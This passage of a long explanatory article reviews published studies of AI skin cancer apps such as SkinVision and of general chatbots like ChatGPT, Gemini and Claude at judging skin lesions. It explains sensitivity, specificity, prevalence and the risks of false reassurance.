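In the same year, researchers at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and other centres published a much larger study, *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App for Skin Cancer*. They tested SkinVision's app on 785 lesions from 372 patients, whose median age was 71. Of these lesions, 418 had looked suspicious to a clinician and 367 were harmless controls. The researchers ran the app after the dermatologist's diagnosis but before any histology result, so nobody could choose cases by their outcome. The app flagged 86.9% of the cancers and premalignant lesions and cleared 70.4% of the harmless lesions.

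SkinVision paid for the study with an unrestricted grant but had no role in its design, analysis or publication. The funding is a reason for some caution, although the result was well below the company's own claim. The 86.9% figure is probably the best published estimate of how well the app performs on pictures taken in a clinic. But it combines melanomas with other cancers and premalignant lesions, and the researchers asked for another study of suspicious pigmented lesions, the group that includes most melanomas.

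The app's sensitivity also differed by phone, at 91.0% on an iPhone and 83.0% on an Android device. If that gap holds in everyday use, the app is nearly twice as likely to miss a cancer on an Android device, although its advertised accuracy is the same for both.

*Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) reports the least favorable results. The Swiss study included 114 high-risk patients at the University Hospital of Basel, 59 of whom had already had a melanoma. Staff photographed every pigmented lesion at least 3 mm across, plus any smaller ones that looked suspicious. SkinVision's app rated 224 of the 1,204 lesions as high risk, nearly two per patient, while dermatologists considered nine suspicious. The app therefore flagged about 25 times as many lesions as the dermatologists did (the paper gives 27, apparently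 from rounded percentages).

Doctors removed 61 of the lesions, and six turned out to be melanomas. In this small sample, the app and the dermatologists had each flagged five of the six melanomas, but the app raised far more false alarms. It cleared 60.0% of the other 55 lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 92.7%.

The app was hard to test fairly in Basel because many of the patients there had a lot of moles or unusual ones. Twenty of the 61 removed lesions were dysplastic naevi, harmless moles that can look much like melanoma. Even so, the app flagged 18.6% of the lesions in Basel, a lower rate than the 23.5% it flagged among pictures that Dutch insurance clients took themselves.

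In *New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting*, Kränke, Tripolt-Droschl and colleagues (2023) tested two programs other than SkinVision's that meet European criteria for medical devices. They ran the programs on several phones at a specialist centre in Graz, Austria, where at least two dermatologists assessed each patient. The patients had come for a preventive skin examination or to have a lesion removed. They were closer to the general public than patients on a surgical list would be, but all of them had already reached a specialist.

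The table compares the main tests of SkinVision's app and gives the year each was published. When two groups chose or photographed the lesions in a test, the table lists both.

| Test | Lesions chosen by / photographed by | Reference standard | Melanomas | Known exclusions | Known link to SkinVision | Sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2015 | Clinicians / clinicians | Histology | 26 | 51 of 195 lesions | – | 73% / 83% |
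| Eindhoven, 2017 | Clinicians / clinicians | Histology for some, clinical examination for the rest | 3 | None for picture quality | – | 80% / 78% |
| Dutch mole clinic, 2017 | Patients / researchers | Dermatologist's view on whether histology was needed | 5 suspected | – | – | 25% / 90% |
| Dutch skin cancer day, 2018 | Visitors / researchers | Dermatologist's examination | None suspected | 90 of 199 lesions, unreadable | – | 67% / 61% |
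| Udrea and colleagues | Clinicians and users / clinicians and users | Histology for cancers, dermatologists' view of photographs for the rest | 138 | Dark skin, nails, scars, broken skin, some poor pictures | Company's user data and dermatologists | 95% / 78% |
| Rotterdam, 2022 | Clinic / clinic | Histology, or dermatologist's diagnosis | Counted with other cancers | – | Research grant | 87% / 70% |
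| Basel, 2022, by histology | Staff / staff | Histology | 6 | Skin types V and VI, unpigmented lesions | – | 83% / 60% |
| Basel, 2022, by combined assessment | Staff / staff | Dermatologist plus two imaging machines | 6 | Skin types V and VI, unpigmented lesions | – | 41% / 83% |

### Why one app can score both 95% and 41%

The two figures don't conflict because they measure different things. The 95% is a share of confirmed cancers and premalignant lesions, while the 41% is not a share of cancers.

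Jahn and colleagues could not remove all 1,204 lesions, so for most of them they used a substitute for histology. They counted a lesion as benign if a dermatologist and two whole-body imaging machines, which run their own AI, all rated it harmless. That was true of 1,129 lesions. At least one of the three rated the remaining 75 suspicious, and the app flagged 31 of these, which gives the 41%. Most of the 75 were probably harmless, since only six of the 61 lesions removed in the study were melanomas. The machines were also prone to false alarms, and one of them cleared only 40% of the removed lesions that were not melanoma, so the app may well be right when its result differs from a machine's. The fairer figure from Basel for the share of melanomas that SkinVision catches is five out of six, and critics who quote the 41% as that share are misreading it.

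The substitute could also have made the app look worse. Of its 224 alarms, 193 concerned lesions that the dermatologist and both machines classified as harmless, and doctors generally did not remove those. If one of them was an early melanoma, the study counted a correct alarm as a false one.

Much of this research measures accuracy against doctors' opinions. *Clinical and technical evidence*, part of a briefing by NICE, which advises the health service in England, covers 14 studies of AI tools for skin lesions, most of which used a dermatologist's examination as the reference standard. The app had its worst sensitivity when it was measured this way in the Dutch mole clinic, where it flagged only two of the eight lesions that a dermatologist wanted to send for histology. It is impossible to tell from that study how many of the eight were cancer.

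**The choice of lesions** affects specificity more than anything else. In the Rotterdam study, the app cleared 80.1% of the control lesions but only 45.5% of the harmless lesions that had looked suspicious to a clinician. The overall figure of 70.4% is an average of the two, weighted by how many of each the researchers happened to include. The percentages imply about 143 suspicious but harmless lesions beside the 367 controls:

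(367 × 0.801 + 143 × 0.455) / 510 ≈ 0.704

With equal numbers of each kind, the same app on the same phones would have had a specificity of about 63%. Jahn and colleagues cite a lower figure from this study, 32.9%, for lesions judged by histology. The app usually clears an obviously ordinary freckle, but people with odd-looking moles, who have a better reason to use it, are much more likely to get a false alarm.

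The way cases are selected can also raise measured sensitivity, as it did with the 90 melanomas from SkinVision's users. Large, dark, irregular melanomas are easier for software to recognise. They are also easier for patients and doctors to notice, so they are more likely to be included in a collection of confirmed cases than small pink ones, which may never be included.

Accuracy scores can leave out the hardest cases. The Munich researchers photographed each of 195 lesions at least three times, then excluded 51 from the analysis. Twenty had pictures that the app could not evaluate. The other 31 had received conflicting ratings, such as high risk from one photograph and low risk from another. A user who takes a single picture of such a lesion gets only one of those ratings, with no hint that a second picture might have changed it.

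Those omissions affected the original Munich analysis, which included 26 melanomas. Udrea and colleagues found 40 confirmed melanomas when they returned to the same 195 lesions, so 14 had apparently been left out. The app had flagged 19 of the 26, or 73%. If every omitted melanoma counted as a miss, it would have flagged 19 of 40, or 48%. That figure is too low, because a user whose picture fails can try again or see a doctor, but 73% is too high, because the app would have given some of the 14 a low rating. Udrea and colleagues included all 40 in their own test, and the newer software flagged 37.

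The problem was even bigger at the Dutch skin cancer day, where visitors chose their own spots. The app could not rate 90 of the 199 lesions, even after up to five attempts by researchers who knew how to use it. Its sensitivity of 67% is based on only the other 109.

The app's software changed between tests. The Munich version applied fixed rules to the patterns in a picture. The version that scored 95% used a neural network to outline the lesion, then measured 24 features of its colour, texture and shape and passed them to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between two groups. By the time of the Rotterdam study, the app was using a CNN. A company that advertises the 95% today is therefore quoting a result from a different kind of program from the one researchers later tested. The new program may be better, but its sensitivity was lower in the Rotterdam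 study, which used different lesions.

The app's ratings also changed. Early versions included a moderate rating, and the app's measured accuracy depended on whether researchers counted it as an alarm. In Eindhoven, doing so raised sensitivity by 17 to 57 percentage points, depending on the version, and lowered specificity by 11 to 45. Counting it as an alarm seems closer to what a user would have experienced, since the app told people with a moderate rating to consult a doctor.

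**Small numbers of melanomas** make all of these comparisons less certain. In Basel, the app caught five of six melanomas, or 83%, but one more miss would have lowered that to 67%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%, which includes the 92.8% that Udrea and colleagues reported for melanoma. So the Basel study gives no firm reason to think the app is worse at catching melanoma than its makers claim. Its evidence on false alarms is much stronger because it rests on hundreds of lesions.

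### Do ready-made photographs treat the apps unfairly?

Makers have a reasonable objection to tests like the one in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which is that researchers who feed an app existing photographs may bypass its checks on picture quality. SkinVision's app, for example, checks each picture before rating it and, according to Udrea and colleagues, refuses any with a shadow or hair across the lesion. Researchers may therefore record a wrong rating for a picture that the app would have refused from a user, who would then have taken a better one.

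This could change some results, since distance and lighting affect the score. The objection also applies to Shah and Agarwal's test, because they uploaded pictures from the Stanford collection. An app's sensitivity in such a test is not an exact forecast of its sensitivity in use.

But ready-made photographs can also help an app, because researchers often pick archived pictures for their sharpness. Freeman and colleagues expected these pictures to be better than the ones people take at home. A camera check deals with blur and framing, but it cannot make the classifier better at telling a melanoma from a mole in a good picture. If an app missed 20 melanomas out of 20, bad photographs would be very unlikely to explain every miss. The objection to archived photographs does not apply to apps that let users upload pictures from their phone's gallery, because any user could do what the researchers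 did.

The tests in Basel and Rotterdam are a better guide to how much the checks help, because staff there used SkinVision's app on phones to check patients in person. Sensitivity was still below 95%, and the Basel study produced 224 alarms. The 95% figure came from running new software on old pictures, though people had taken those pictures with earlier versions of the app. A company that relies on that figure cannot reasonably dismiss every test that uses stored photographs.

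The fairest test would let people choose their own spots and photograph them with the app at home, then follow up every spot, including those rated low-risk and those the camera could not capture. Udrea and colleagues argue, on weak evidence, that home photography need not reduce accuracy. Their software flagged 92.2% of the melanomas that users had photographed and 93.8% of those from clinics, but an earlier version of the software had already picked out the users' melanomas.

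*From ABCD to AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that apps claiming 95% in tests on past cases often struggle to reach 80% when ordinary people use them. Poor lighting, cheaper cameras and unpigmented lesions make this plausible, but the paper states it more firmly than the evidence allows, because few studies have had ordinary people use the apps themselves. One study, published in 2025, tested a phone algorithm outside a professional setting and found a sensitivity of 76.9% and a specificity of 80.9%. The researchers had expected it to do worse than in a clinic and still judged it reliable enough for people without medical training, although it missed nearly one in four of the lesions it should have flagged.

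## What does a low-risk or high-risk result mean for someone at home?

Researchers who test an app usually try to establish which lesions are cancer, then count how many the app rated correctly. Someone at home has only the rating and wants to know how likely the spot is to be cancer. Statisticians call this the result's predictive value. It depends on the app's sensitivity and specificity, and on prevalence, which is how common cancer is among the spots being checked.

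### A thousand spots

Suppose people check 1,000 lesions at home and 10 are cancers, an assumed prevalence of 1%. Suppose also that the app has 87% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the rounded results for SkinVision's app in the Rotterdam study, *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App*.

The app flags about 9 of the 10 cancers and misses about 1. It also flags 297 of the 990 harmless lesions and clears the other 693. About 306 people therefore see a high-risk result, and only 3% of them have cancer. Of the roughly 694 lesions it clears, 99.8% are harmless.

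The 99.8% figure makes the app look better than it is, because 99% of the lesions were harmless to begin with. A program that cleared every photograph without analysing it would be right 99% of the time and find no cancers. It is better to judge the app by how much its result changes the chance of cancer. A low rating lowers that chance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 530, while a high rating raises it to about 1 in 35.

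The same app gives very different answers if 10% of the lesions are cancers, which is again an assumption:

| Per 1,000 lesions | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | about 9 | 87 |
| Cancers missed | about 1 | 13 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 297 | 270 |
| Harmless lesions cleared | 693 | 630 |
| Chance that a flagged lesion is cancer | 3% | 24% |
| Chance that a cleared lesion is harmless | 99.8% | 98% |
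| Share a "clear everything" program gets right | 99% | 90% |

If 10% of the lesions checked are cancers, about 1 in 50 of those rated low-risk is still a cancer. That is twice the risk that the average user in the first example had before checking.

The 24% is probably too high, because lesions in a group with that much cancer tend to look odd even when they are harmless. In Rotterdam, the app cleared only 45.5% of the harmless lesions that looked suspicious. At that rate, a flagged lesion would be cancer about 15% of the time. When only 1% of lesions are cancer, most alarms are false even if the app is much better at clearing harmless lesions, as Smak Gregoor and colleagues point out. If it cleared 90% of them, a flagged lesion would be cancer about 8% of the time.

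### Which prevalence is realistic?

Nobody has diagnosed every spot that app users photograph, so the true share that are cancerous is unknown. The Dutch insurance data allow a rough estimate. Of the 18,960 users, 773 (4.1%) had a skin cancer claim in the year studied. Dividing 773 by the 64,128 checks gives 1.2%. Repeat pictures of the same spot make that figure too low, and cancers that nobody photographed make it too high.

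SkinVision's *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent* reports more than 100,000 checks in Belgium in 2025 and "hundreds" of confirmed cancers. That is under 1% of checks, but the company can count only the cancers it hears about, so 1% seems a reasonable assumption for ordinary use.

That figure is much too low for people with a specific reason to worry. Ghent University Hospital ran a clinic for patients with one or two lesions that were new, changing, growing fast, not healing or unlike their other moles. According to TrialX's *ARTIficial Intelligence-based Smartphone Application for Skin Cancer Detection*, at least 13% of these patients had skin cancer, including 4% with melanoma. In a small Dutch pilot among GP patients, *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, 10 of 45 lesions were cancerous or precancerous.

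SkinVision's self-reported figures for Dutch primary care seem to lie in between. The app rated a fifth of users high risk, and 24% of those reported a cancer. That would mean the app flagged a cancer in about 5% of all users, though people with a diagnosis may have been more likely to answer.

Published calculations differ partly because they assume different rates of skin cancer. In Freeman and colleagues' example of 1,000 adults, 3% of whom have a melanoma, the app would miss 4 of the 30 melanomas and raise more than 200 false alarms. Melanoma is much rarer among likely users. In a Dutch trial of SkinVision's app described in MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*, doctors confirmed a melanoma within a year in about 0.3% of participants. Jahn and colleagues cite a much more pessimistic calculation, in which only 1.2% of alarms would be cancer. It uses the yearly rate of new non-melanoma skin cancers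 in the whole British population, which probably understates the cancer risk of a spot that worried someone enough to photograph it.

A low rating also applies only to the spot in the picture. Among the Dutch users who got only low ratings, 2.8% had a skin cancer claim that year, compared with 6.3% of those with at least one high rating. The claims don't show whether the app missed the cancers in the low-rating group or the users never photographed them.

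### Checking twenty moles, or one mole twenty times

People may use an app to check more than one spot. If someone checks 20 harmless moles with an app that has a specificity of 95%, far better than the 70% above, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%. The chance of at least one is therefore 64%. With a specificity of 70%, a false alarm would be almost certain, and the user could expect about six.

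These figures assume that the app's errors are independent of each other, which is probably wrong. One person's moles often look alike, and the same phone and bathroom light affect every picture, so an app that misreads one mole is more likely to misread the next. False alarms would then be concentrated among some people, often those with many unusual moles, while others would get none. The average would still be one false alarm per 20 moles at 95% specificity, but fewer than 64% of people would get any.

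The Dutch data fit this pattern. About a quarter of checks received a high rating from the software or a dermatologist. If each user had made 3.4 independent checks, about 60% would have received at least one high rating, but only 37% did. Clustering may explain part of the gap. Uneven use may also contribute, since someone who checked a single spot had only one chance of a high rating.

Checking every mole also makes a high-risk result less likely, on average, to mean cancer. If someone checks the one spot that worries them and then 19 ordinary moles, the average chance of cancer per spot falls, because ordinary moles are less likely to be cancerous. A high-risk result on an ordinary mole is therefore more likely to be a false alarm than the same result on the first spot.

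Repeat photos of the same mole can also get conflicting ratings. In the Munich test of SkinVision's original app, 18 of the 195 lesions got three different ratings (low, moderate and high) from three pictures. How a user responds to conflicting ratings changes the accuracy of the check. With the app that has 87% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and assuming that errors on three pictures are independent, a user who acts on any high rating would catch nearly every cancer but get the all-clear for only 34% of harmless moles. A user who treats any low rating as an all-clear would catch only 66% of cancers.

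In practice, both shifts would be smaller, because a mole with a misleading shape has that shape in every picture. But an anxious person who keeps taking pictures until one gets a low-risk result is following the second rule, perhaps without realising it.

### How bad is each mistake?

Delay is the main harm of a missed melanoma. Most of the evidence on delay concerns patients who waited for further treatment after a biopsy had found the cancer. *What is Elective Oncologic Surgery in the Time of COVID-19?*, a review of surgical delays, describes an analysis of 153,219 American melanoma patients. Overall survival was clearly worse only when treatment began 90 days or more after diagnosis. But for stage I melanomas, the early cancers a self-check is meant to catch, survival worsened with each additional month of delay.

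*Analysis of Time Between Skin Lesion and Lymph Node Biopsies* found that melanoma was no more likely to have reached the lymph nodes after longer waits between the skin and lymph node biopsies, up to 90 days. *Implications of wait times for sentinel node biopsy on melanoma disease progression* studied 1,625 British patients and found that the disease progressed before surgery in 1.54% of those who waited more than 90 days and 0.34% of those who did not. The melanoma deposits in the nodes were also about twice as large in the group that waited longer. These findings may not conflict, because the first study covered only waits of up to 90 days and the second found harm in patients who waited longer than that.

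False reassurance could well be worse than the delays in these studies. Many of the patients had the original tumour cut out before or during the wait, whereas a melanoma that an app has rated low-risk stays in the skin and can keep growing. The delay then lasts until the person notices another change or someone else spots it. The studies also cannot fully separate the effect of waiting from the reasons for it. For example, doctors may treat the most worrying cases sooner, which would make long waits look safer than they are.

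The melanoma that SkinVision's app rated low-risk in Basel was 0.9 mm thick and still at stage IA. It would have moved into the next thickness category, which has a worse outlook, if it had grown beyond 1 mm.

A false alarm usually does much less harm. The Basel dermatologists found very few of the app's alarms suspicious, so a specialist would probably dismiss most false alarms after a look. But some lead to surgery. Smak Gregoor and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors remove about eight harmless moles for every melanoma, and the Dutch app users had roughly twice as many biopsies and excisions at their GP as similar people without the app.

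Jahn and colleagues warn that relying on the app could mean removing 259 lesions to find one melanoma. They calculated that number by multiplying a typical figure for dermatologists, 9.6, by the app's 27-fold rate of alarms. Their own patients had about 45 alarms for each melanoma the app flagged, which is still a lot but far fewer than 259.

Worry is harder to measure. Only one of the 114 patients surveyed by Jahn and colleagues said the app had increased their fear of skin cancer, but the researchers had withheld the app's ratings from patients because so many were false alarms.

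In the example with 1% prevalence, the app raises about 34 false alarms for every cancer it flags. Most of those cancers would be keratinocyte cancers, for which a few months' delay usually matters less than for melanoma. If one cancer in ten is a melanoma, roughly the proportion among people offered the app in the Dutch trial, the app raises about 340 false alarms for each melanoma it flags. It would miss one melanoma in about 7,700 checks, assuming it detects melanoma as well as other cancers.

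That is a small risk for one person, but SkinVision counted more than 600,000 checks in the Netherlands in 2025. At the same rates, the software alone would miss about 80 melanomas and raise about 180,000 false alarms in that many checks. If it missed 30% of melanomas, close to the share that *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* reports from some studies, it would miss about 180. Review by dermatologists could lower both kinds of error. No calculation can settle how many needless appointments are acceptable to avoid one missed melanoma, but a single appointment is a small burden for someone with a high rating, even at a 3% chance of cancer.

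### Why a changing mole still needs a doctor

A mole that has changed is more likely to be cancer, even before the app rates it. If the 13% risk from the Ghent clinic applies, a low rating from the app in the example lowers the estimated risk from 13% to about 2.7%, or 1 in 37. That is still well above the 1% assumed for the average user before checking, so someone who would see a doctor about a 1% risk has no reason to cancel the appointment after a low rating.

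Ghent's later study of the SkinVision app found a sensitivity of 83%. SkinVision objects that the study took place in a high-risk group at an academic clinic and cannot be extrapolated to the broader population. That objection is fair for someone checking an ordinary mole, but less persuasive for someone whose mole has changed, because the study recruited people with that kind of lesion.

Meertens, Willems and colleagues, in *Cost-Effectiveness of an AI-Based Smartphone App*, drew on the Ghent study to model what happens when people use the app before the usual route to a diagnosis. The app route detected 60% of melanomas, compared with 87% for usual care. Some loss is to be expected when the app decides who sees a doctor, because the app must flag a melanoma before the doctor has a chance to recognise it.

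An app may help people who would otherwise have done nothing, because a high rating may lead to a diagnosis months earlier. Whether this outweighs the harm to people it wrongly reassures depends on how many users would have done nothing. Suppose 1,000 people have worrying spots, 130 of which are cancers, as in Ghent. If 100 of the people would have done nothing, they have about 13 of the cancers, and the app flags 11. The other 900 would have seen a doctor. They have 117 cancers, and the app rates 15 of them low-risk. In the Dutch GP pilot, 54% of patients with a harmless lesion and a low rating said they would cancel their appointment. If about half of the people with those 15 cancers also stay at home, doctors miss the chance to see about 8 cancers. Overall, doctors see about three more cancers with the app than without it. If only 50 people would have done nothing, doctors see slightly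 fewer cancers with the app.

This calculation favours the app, because it assumes that everyone with a high rating goes to the doctor and that the doctor recognises every cancer. Still, the reply has some merit, because an app could help people who avoid doctors, even if it misses some of their cancers.

A low-risk result doesn't justify cancelling a doctor's visit. In IEEE Spectrum's *Skin Monitoring Apps Fail to Detect Melanomas*, Jon Deeks, one of Freeman's co-authors, says the worst case is that an app rates a melanoma as low-risk and someone who would previously have gone to the doctor stays at home.

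Plain advice, like an app, may also get some people to see a doctor when they would otherwise do nothing, and it carries no risk of a false low rating. In the Dutch trial, researchers told the group without the app to see their GP about any lesion that worried them. Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, suggested that taking part may have prompted people in that group to get suspicious spots checked.

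## Are general AI chatbots any better at judging a skin lesion?

Published tests give little reason to think general chatbots are any better. ChatGPT did slightly better than three phone apps in one small comparison, but every chatbot in the tests below missed many cancers, flagged many harmless lesions, or did both. In October 2026, two of the newest models did worse than an image classifier of a type that dates from 2015.

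### How a chatbot differs from an app

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on multimodal large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and images and write a reply one word or fragment at a time. The reply depends on both the photograph and the user's message, so a user can mention that a mole bleeds, or ask why the answer was reassuring. Most dedicated apps allow little of this. But the chatbot writes its explanation the same way as the rest of the reply, and it can be convincing without describing how the program reached its answer.

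Unlike a dedicated app, a chatbot has no fixed cut-off for flagging a mole. How suspicious a lesion must look before the chatbot mentions cancer depends on the model, the user's wording and partly on chance, because the software usually picks each word at random from the more likely options. The same photograph can therefore get different replies, though some chatbots are more consistent than others. In a test on photographs of psoriasis, Boostani (2026) found better agreement between repeated runs for OpenAI's models than for Claude or Gemini.

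A company can also replace the model behind its assistant within months, and test results for the old model may be a poor guide to the new one. General assistants are usually not approved for medical use, so their makers have not had to prove to a regulator that the assistants can judge moles.

### ChatGPT against three apps

Shah and Agarwal tested GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that was already old when they published their results in January 2026. They gave it and three apps the same 102 photographs from the Stanford set, with 17 cancers and 17 harmless lesions in each of three skin-tone groups.

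| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers flagged, types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 59% | 80% | 9 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Skin Scanner | 51% | 61% | 9 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Rash ID | 43% | 65% | 8 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Rash Detector | 33% | 82% | 3 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 6 of 17 |

ChatGPT was free, while the apps cost between $5 and $10 a week. It flagged the most cancers but still missed 21 of 51. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 45% to 71%, and it flagged only four more cancers than Skin Scanner. The differences between skin tones are too small to interpret. The cancers that all four products missed included a Kaposi sarcoma on dark skin, which ChatGPT misidentified as the harmless darkening that inflammation can leave behind.

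Shah and Agarwal also tried to improve ChatGPT by building a custom version with the other 554 pictures in the set, but it did no better. They suggest that 554 pictures may have been too few. The custom version also probably only stored the pictures as reference material, without changing how the underlying model reads an image.

### The question changes the answer

In March 2026, *From ABCD to AI* tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 could label 100 close-up photographs as benign or malignant. Each model missed about half of the 50 cancers, and all three missed the same 20. Gemini 3 rarely raised a false alarm, correctly labeling 47 of the 50 harmless lesions as benign.

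A slightly later Gemini model seemed far more likely to raise an alarm in another test from the same months. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the three most likely diagnoses for each of the 656 photographs in the full Stanford set. They counted any cancer on the list as an alarm. By that rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 81.3% of the cancers but cleared only 22.9% of the harmless lesions.

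The two tests used different pictures, so the difference in questions cannot explain the whole contrast in results. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tested one model with both kinds of question on the same 460 lesions. When GPT-5.2 was asked for three diagnoses, its list included the right one for 87.0% of the cancers, but it classified only 56.5% of them as malignant when asked directly. A list of three gives a model more chances to include the right cancer, but the user must then decide what to do if melanoma is listed third.

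The table gives each model's results for cancer of any kind. It includes a test of GPT-5.5 by Frederickson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPT Fusion*.

| Model | Test | Images | What counted as an alarm | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Shah and Agarwal | 102 clinic photographs | Diagnosis of a cancer | 59% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | *From ABCD to AI* | 100 close-ups | "Malignant" label | 48% | 82% |
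| Gemini 3 | *From ABCD to AI* | 100 close-ups | "Malignant" label | 48% | 94% |
| Grok 4 | *From ABCD to AI* | 100 close-ups | "Malignant" label | 52% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | Frederickson and colleagues | 460 dermoscopy images | "Malignant" label | 57% | 55% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Bhagwat and colleagues | 656 clinic photographs | Any cancer among three diagnoses | 67% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bhagwat and colleagues | 656 clinic photographs | Any cancer among three diagnoses | 81% | 23% |
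| GPT-5.5 | Frederickson and colleagues | 1,009 lesions, mainly dermoscopy | "Malignant" label | 84% | 53% |

The newer models in the table flag more cancers but also raise more false alarms. A lower cut-off would produce the same pattern, so the higher sensitivity doesn't prove that the models have become better at telling cancers from moles.

ChatGPT 5.2 can be roughly compared with SkinVision, a dedicated app, on lesions that had already worried a clinician. SkinVision cleared about the same share of harmless lesions in Rotterdam as ChatGPT 5.2 did on the Stanford photographs. But the app flagged 87% of the cancers and premalignant lesions, while ChatGPT 5.2 flagged 67% of the cancers. The real gap may be smaller, because the patients were different and the Stanford set has more dark skin and more rare cancers.

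Results conflict on whether chatbots do worse on darker skin. Bhagwat and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 3, with 3 for putting the correct diagnosis first. On cancers, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2.1 for light and medium skin but only 0.65 for dark skin, and ChatGPT 5.2 also did worse on dark skin. On dermoscopy images, GPT-5.2 did not do worse on darker skin. When asked whether a lesion was malignant, it flagged about 80% of the cancers in the two darkest groups and 38% to 48% in the three lightest. Each group had only around 40 to 50 cancers, and the two sets contain different diseases, so neither result settles whether a chatbot is safer for one skin tone than another.

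### The newest models tested

In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested two leading models of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. He selected 200 lesions with histology results from a public collection. Half were harmless, and half were cancers or actinic keratoses. Each model received a close-up and a dermoscopy image of every lesion and had to choose among six diagnoses.

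One chatbot was right about 84 lesions and the other about 85, or about 42% each. Lynch had taken a CNN that Google first published in 2015 and trained it further on public skin images for about twenty minutes. It was right about 125. The CNN had the advantage of being trained for this task, perhaps on pictures much like those in the test, and a well-made dedicated app should have the same advantage.

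The 42% is not a sensitivity, because a chatbot that mistakes a basal cell carcinoma for a squamous cell carcinoma gets the diagnosis wrong but still sends the patient to a doctor. But some errors were more dangerous. Both chatbots identified a thin melanoma on an ear as a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, and advised that the patient could be discharged.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable test of GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Their accuracy on skin lesions is unknown and cannot be inferred from the older results.

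A chatbot may do better if it doesn't have to read the picture. In the GPT-5.5 test, the model recognised 72.0% of melanomas from the images and correctly ruled out melanoma in 60.6% of the other lesions. A group of 90 CNNs working together scored 85.2% and 88.0%. When Frederickson and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the results from these CNNs and one other, without any images, its figures rose to 85.2% and 87.5%. It detected no more melanomas than the 90 CNNs did, but it flagged more cancers overall, with some extra false alarms. An assistant could therefore use a specialised program to analyse the image and a chatbot to question the user and explain the result. The program would need to work on phone photographs, whereas these CNNs relied mainly on dermoscopy.

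### What specialised models can do with good images

The best evidence on specialised models comes from a June 2026 study in *JAMA Dermatology* by Julien Anriot and colleagues. It compared three AI systems with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases, including rare and atypical lesions. According to HMP Global Learning Network, each physician judged 100 random cases, while the AI systems judged all 1,117.

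The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that physicians choosing among nine diagnostic categories were right 65.9% of the time on average. Their accuracy ranged from 59.1% for those with less than a year of dermoscopy experience to 74.2% for those with more than ten years. On the same task, an older CNN scored 56.7% and PanDerm, a large model for skin images, scored 72.2%. PanDerm was also much better than the average physician at recognising harmless lesions, with a specificity of 94% against 65%, but the most experienced dermatologists caught the largest share of cancers.

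PanDerm achieved this with dermoscopy images, which an ordinary phone cannot take without an extra lens. A second version, which also used ordinary photographs and patient details, scored only 66.3%. A person at home has only the ordinary photograph and the details, not the dermoscopy image that contributed most to the accuracy. A clinician had also picked out the lesion beforehand in each case, which a home user must do alone.

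General chatbots have had mixed results on ordinary photographs. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on three public image collections and on photographs from hospital consultations. The model listed the right diagnosis among its first three for 32% to 49% of the public cases, but for only 25% of the hospital cases. Picture quality cannot fully explain the gap, because the model did best on the public collection of photographs that people had taken themselves. The hospital patients were more often seriously ill, and their conditions were probably harder to recognise.

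The most favorable result for a chatbot came from that same collection of self-taken photos. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) measured how often a model's first diagnosis matched the joint first choice of two dermatologists. Gemini 3 Flash matched it in 29.1% of cases, and a third dermatologist did so in 28.6%. However, the collection contains many rashes and infections, and the models were compared only with dermatologists' opinions of a photograph, so the result is little evidence that a chatbot can spot a melanoma.

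### What a conversation adds

A chatbot's most plausible advantage is its ability to take a medical history. The largest apparent benefit was in *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), an Indiana University comparison on 68 biopsied pigmented lesions. Dermflow, a commercial dermatology assistant, flagged 46 of the 49 melanomas and 2 of the 19 other lesions. Claude Sonnet 4, the general model, flagged 40 of the melanomas and 9 of the other lesions.

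Dermflow received each patient's history and picture, while Claude received only the picture. Dermflow is built on Claude with extra dermatology training, so any difference in their results could come from the history, the training or both. One of the researchers had advised on Dermflow's development, and Dermflow also screened the photographs for quality before they were included.

Dermflow's specificity of 89.5% is also less reassuring than it sounds. Fifteen of the 19 lesions that were not melanoma were atypical, and an "atypical" diagnosis did not count as a false alarm. The program's list included an atypical or malignant diagnosis for 65 of the 68 lesions, so it would have given an all-clear to three people at most. That may have been right for these patients, since doctors had wanted a biopsy of every lesion, but these results reveal almost nothing about how Dermflow would handle ordinary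 moles.

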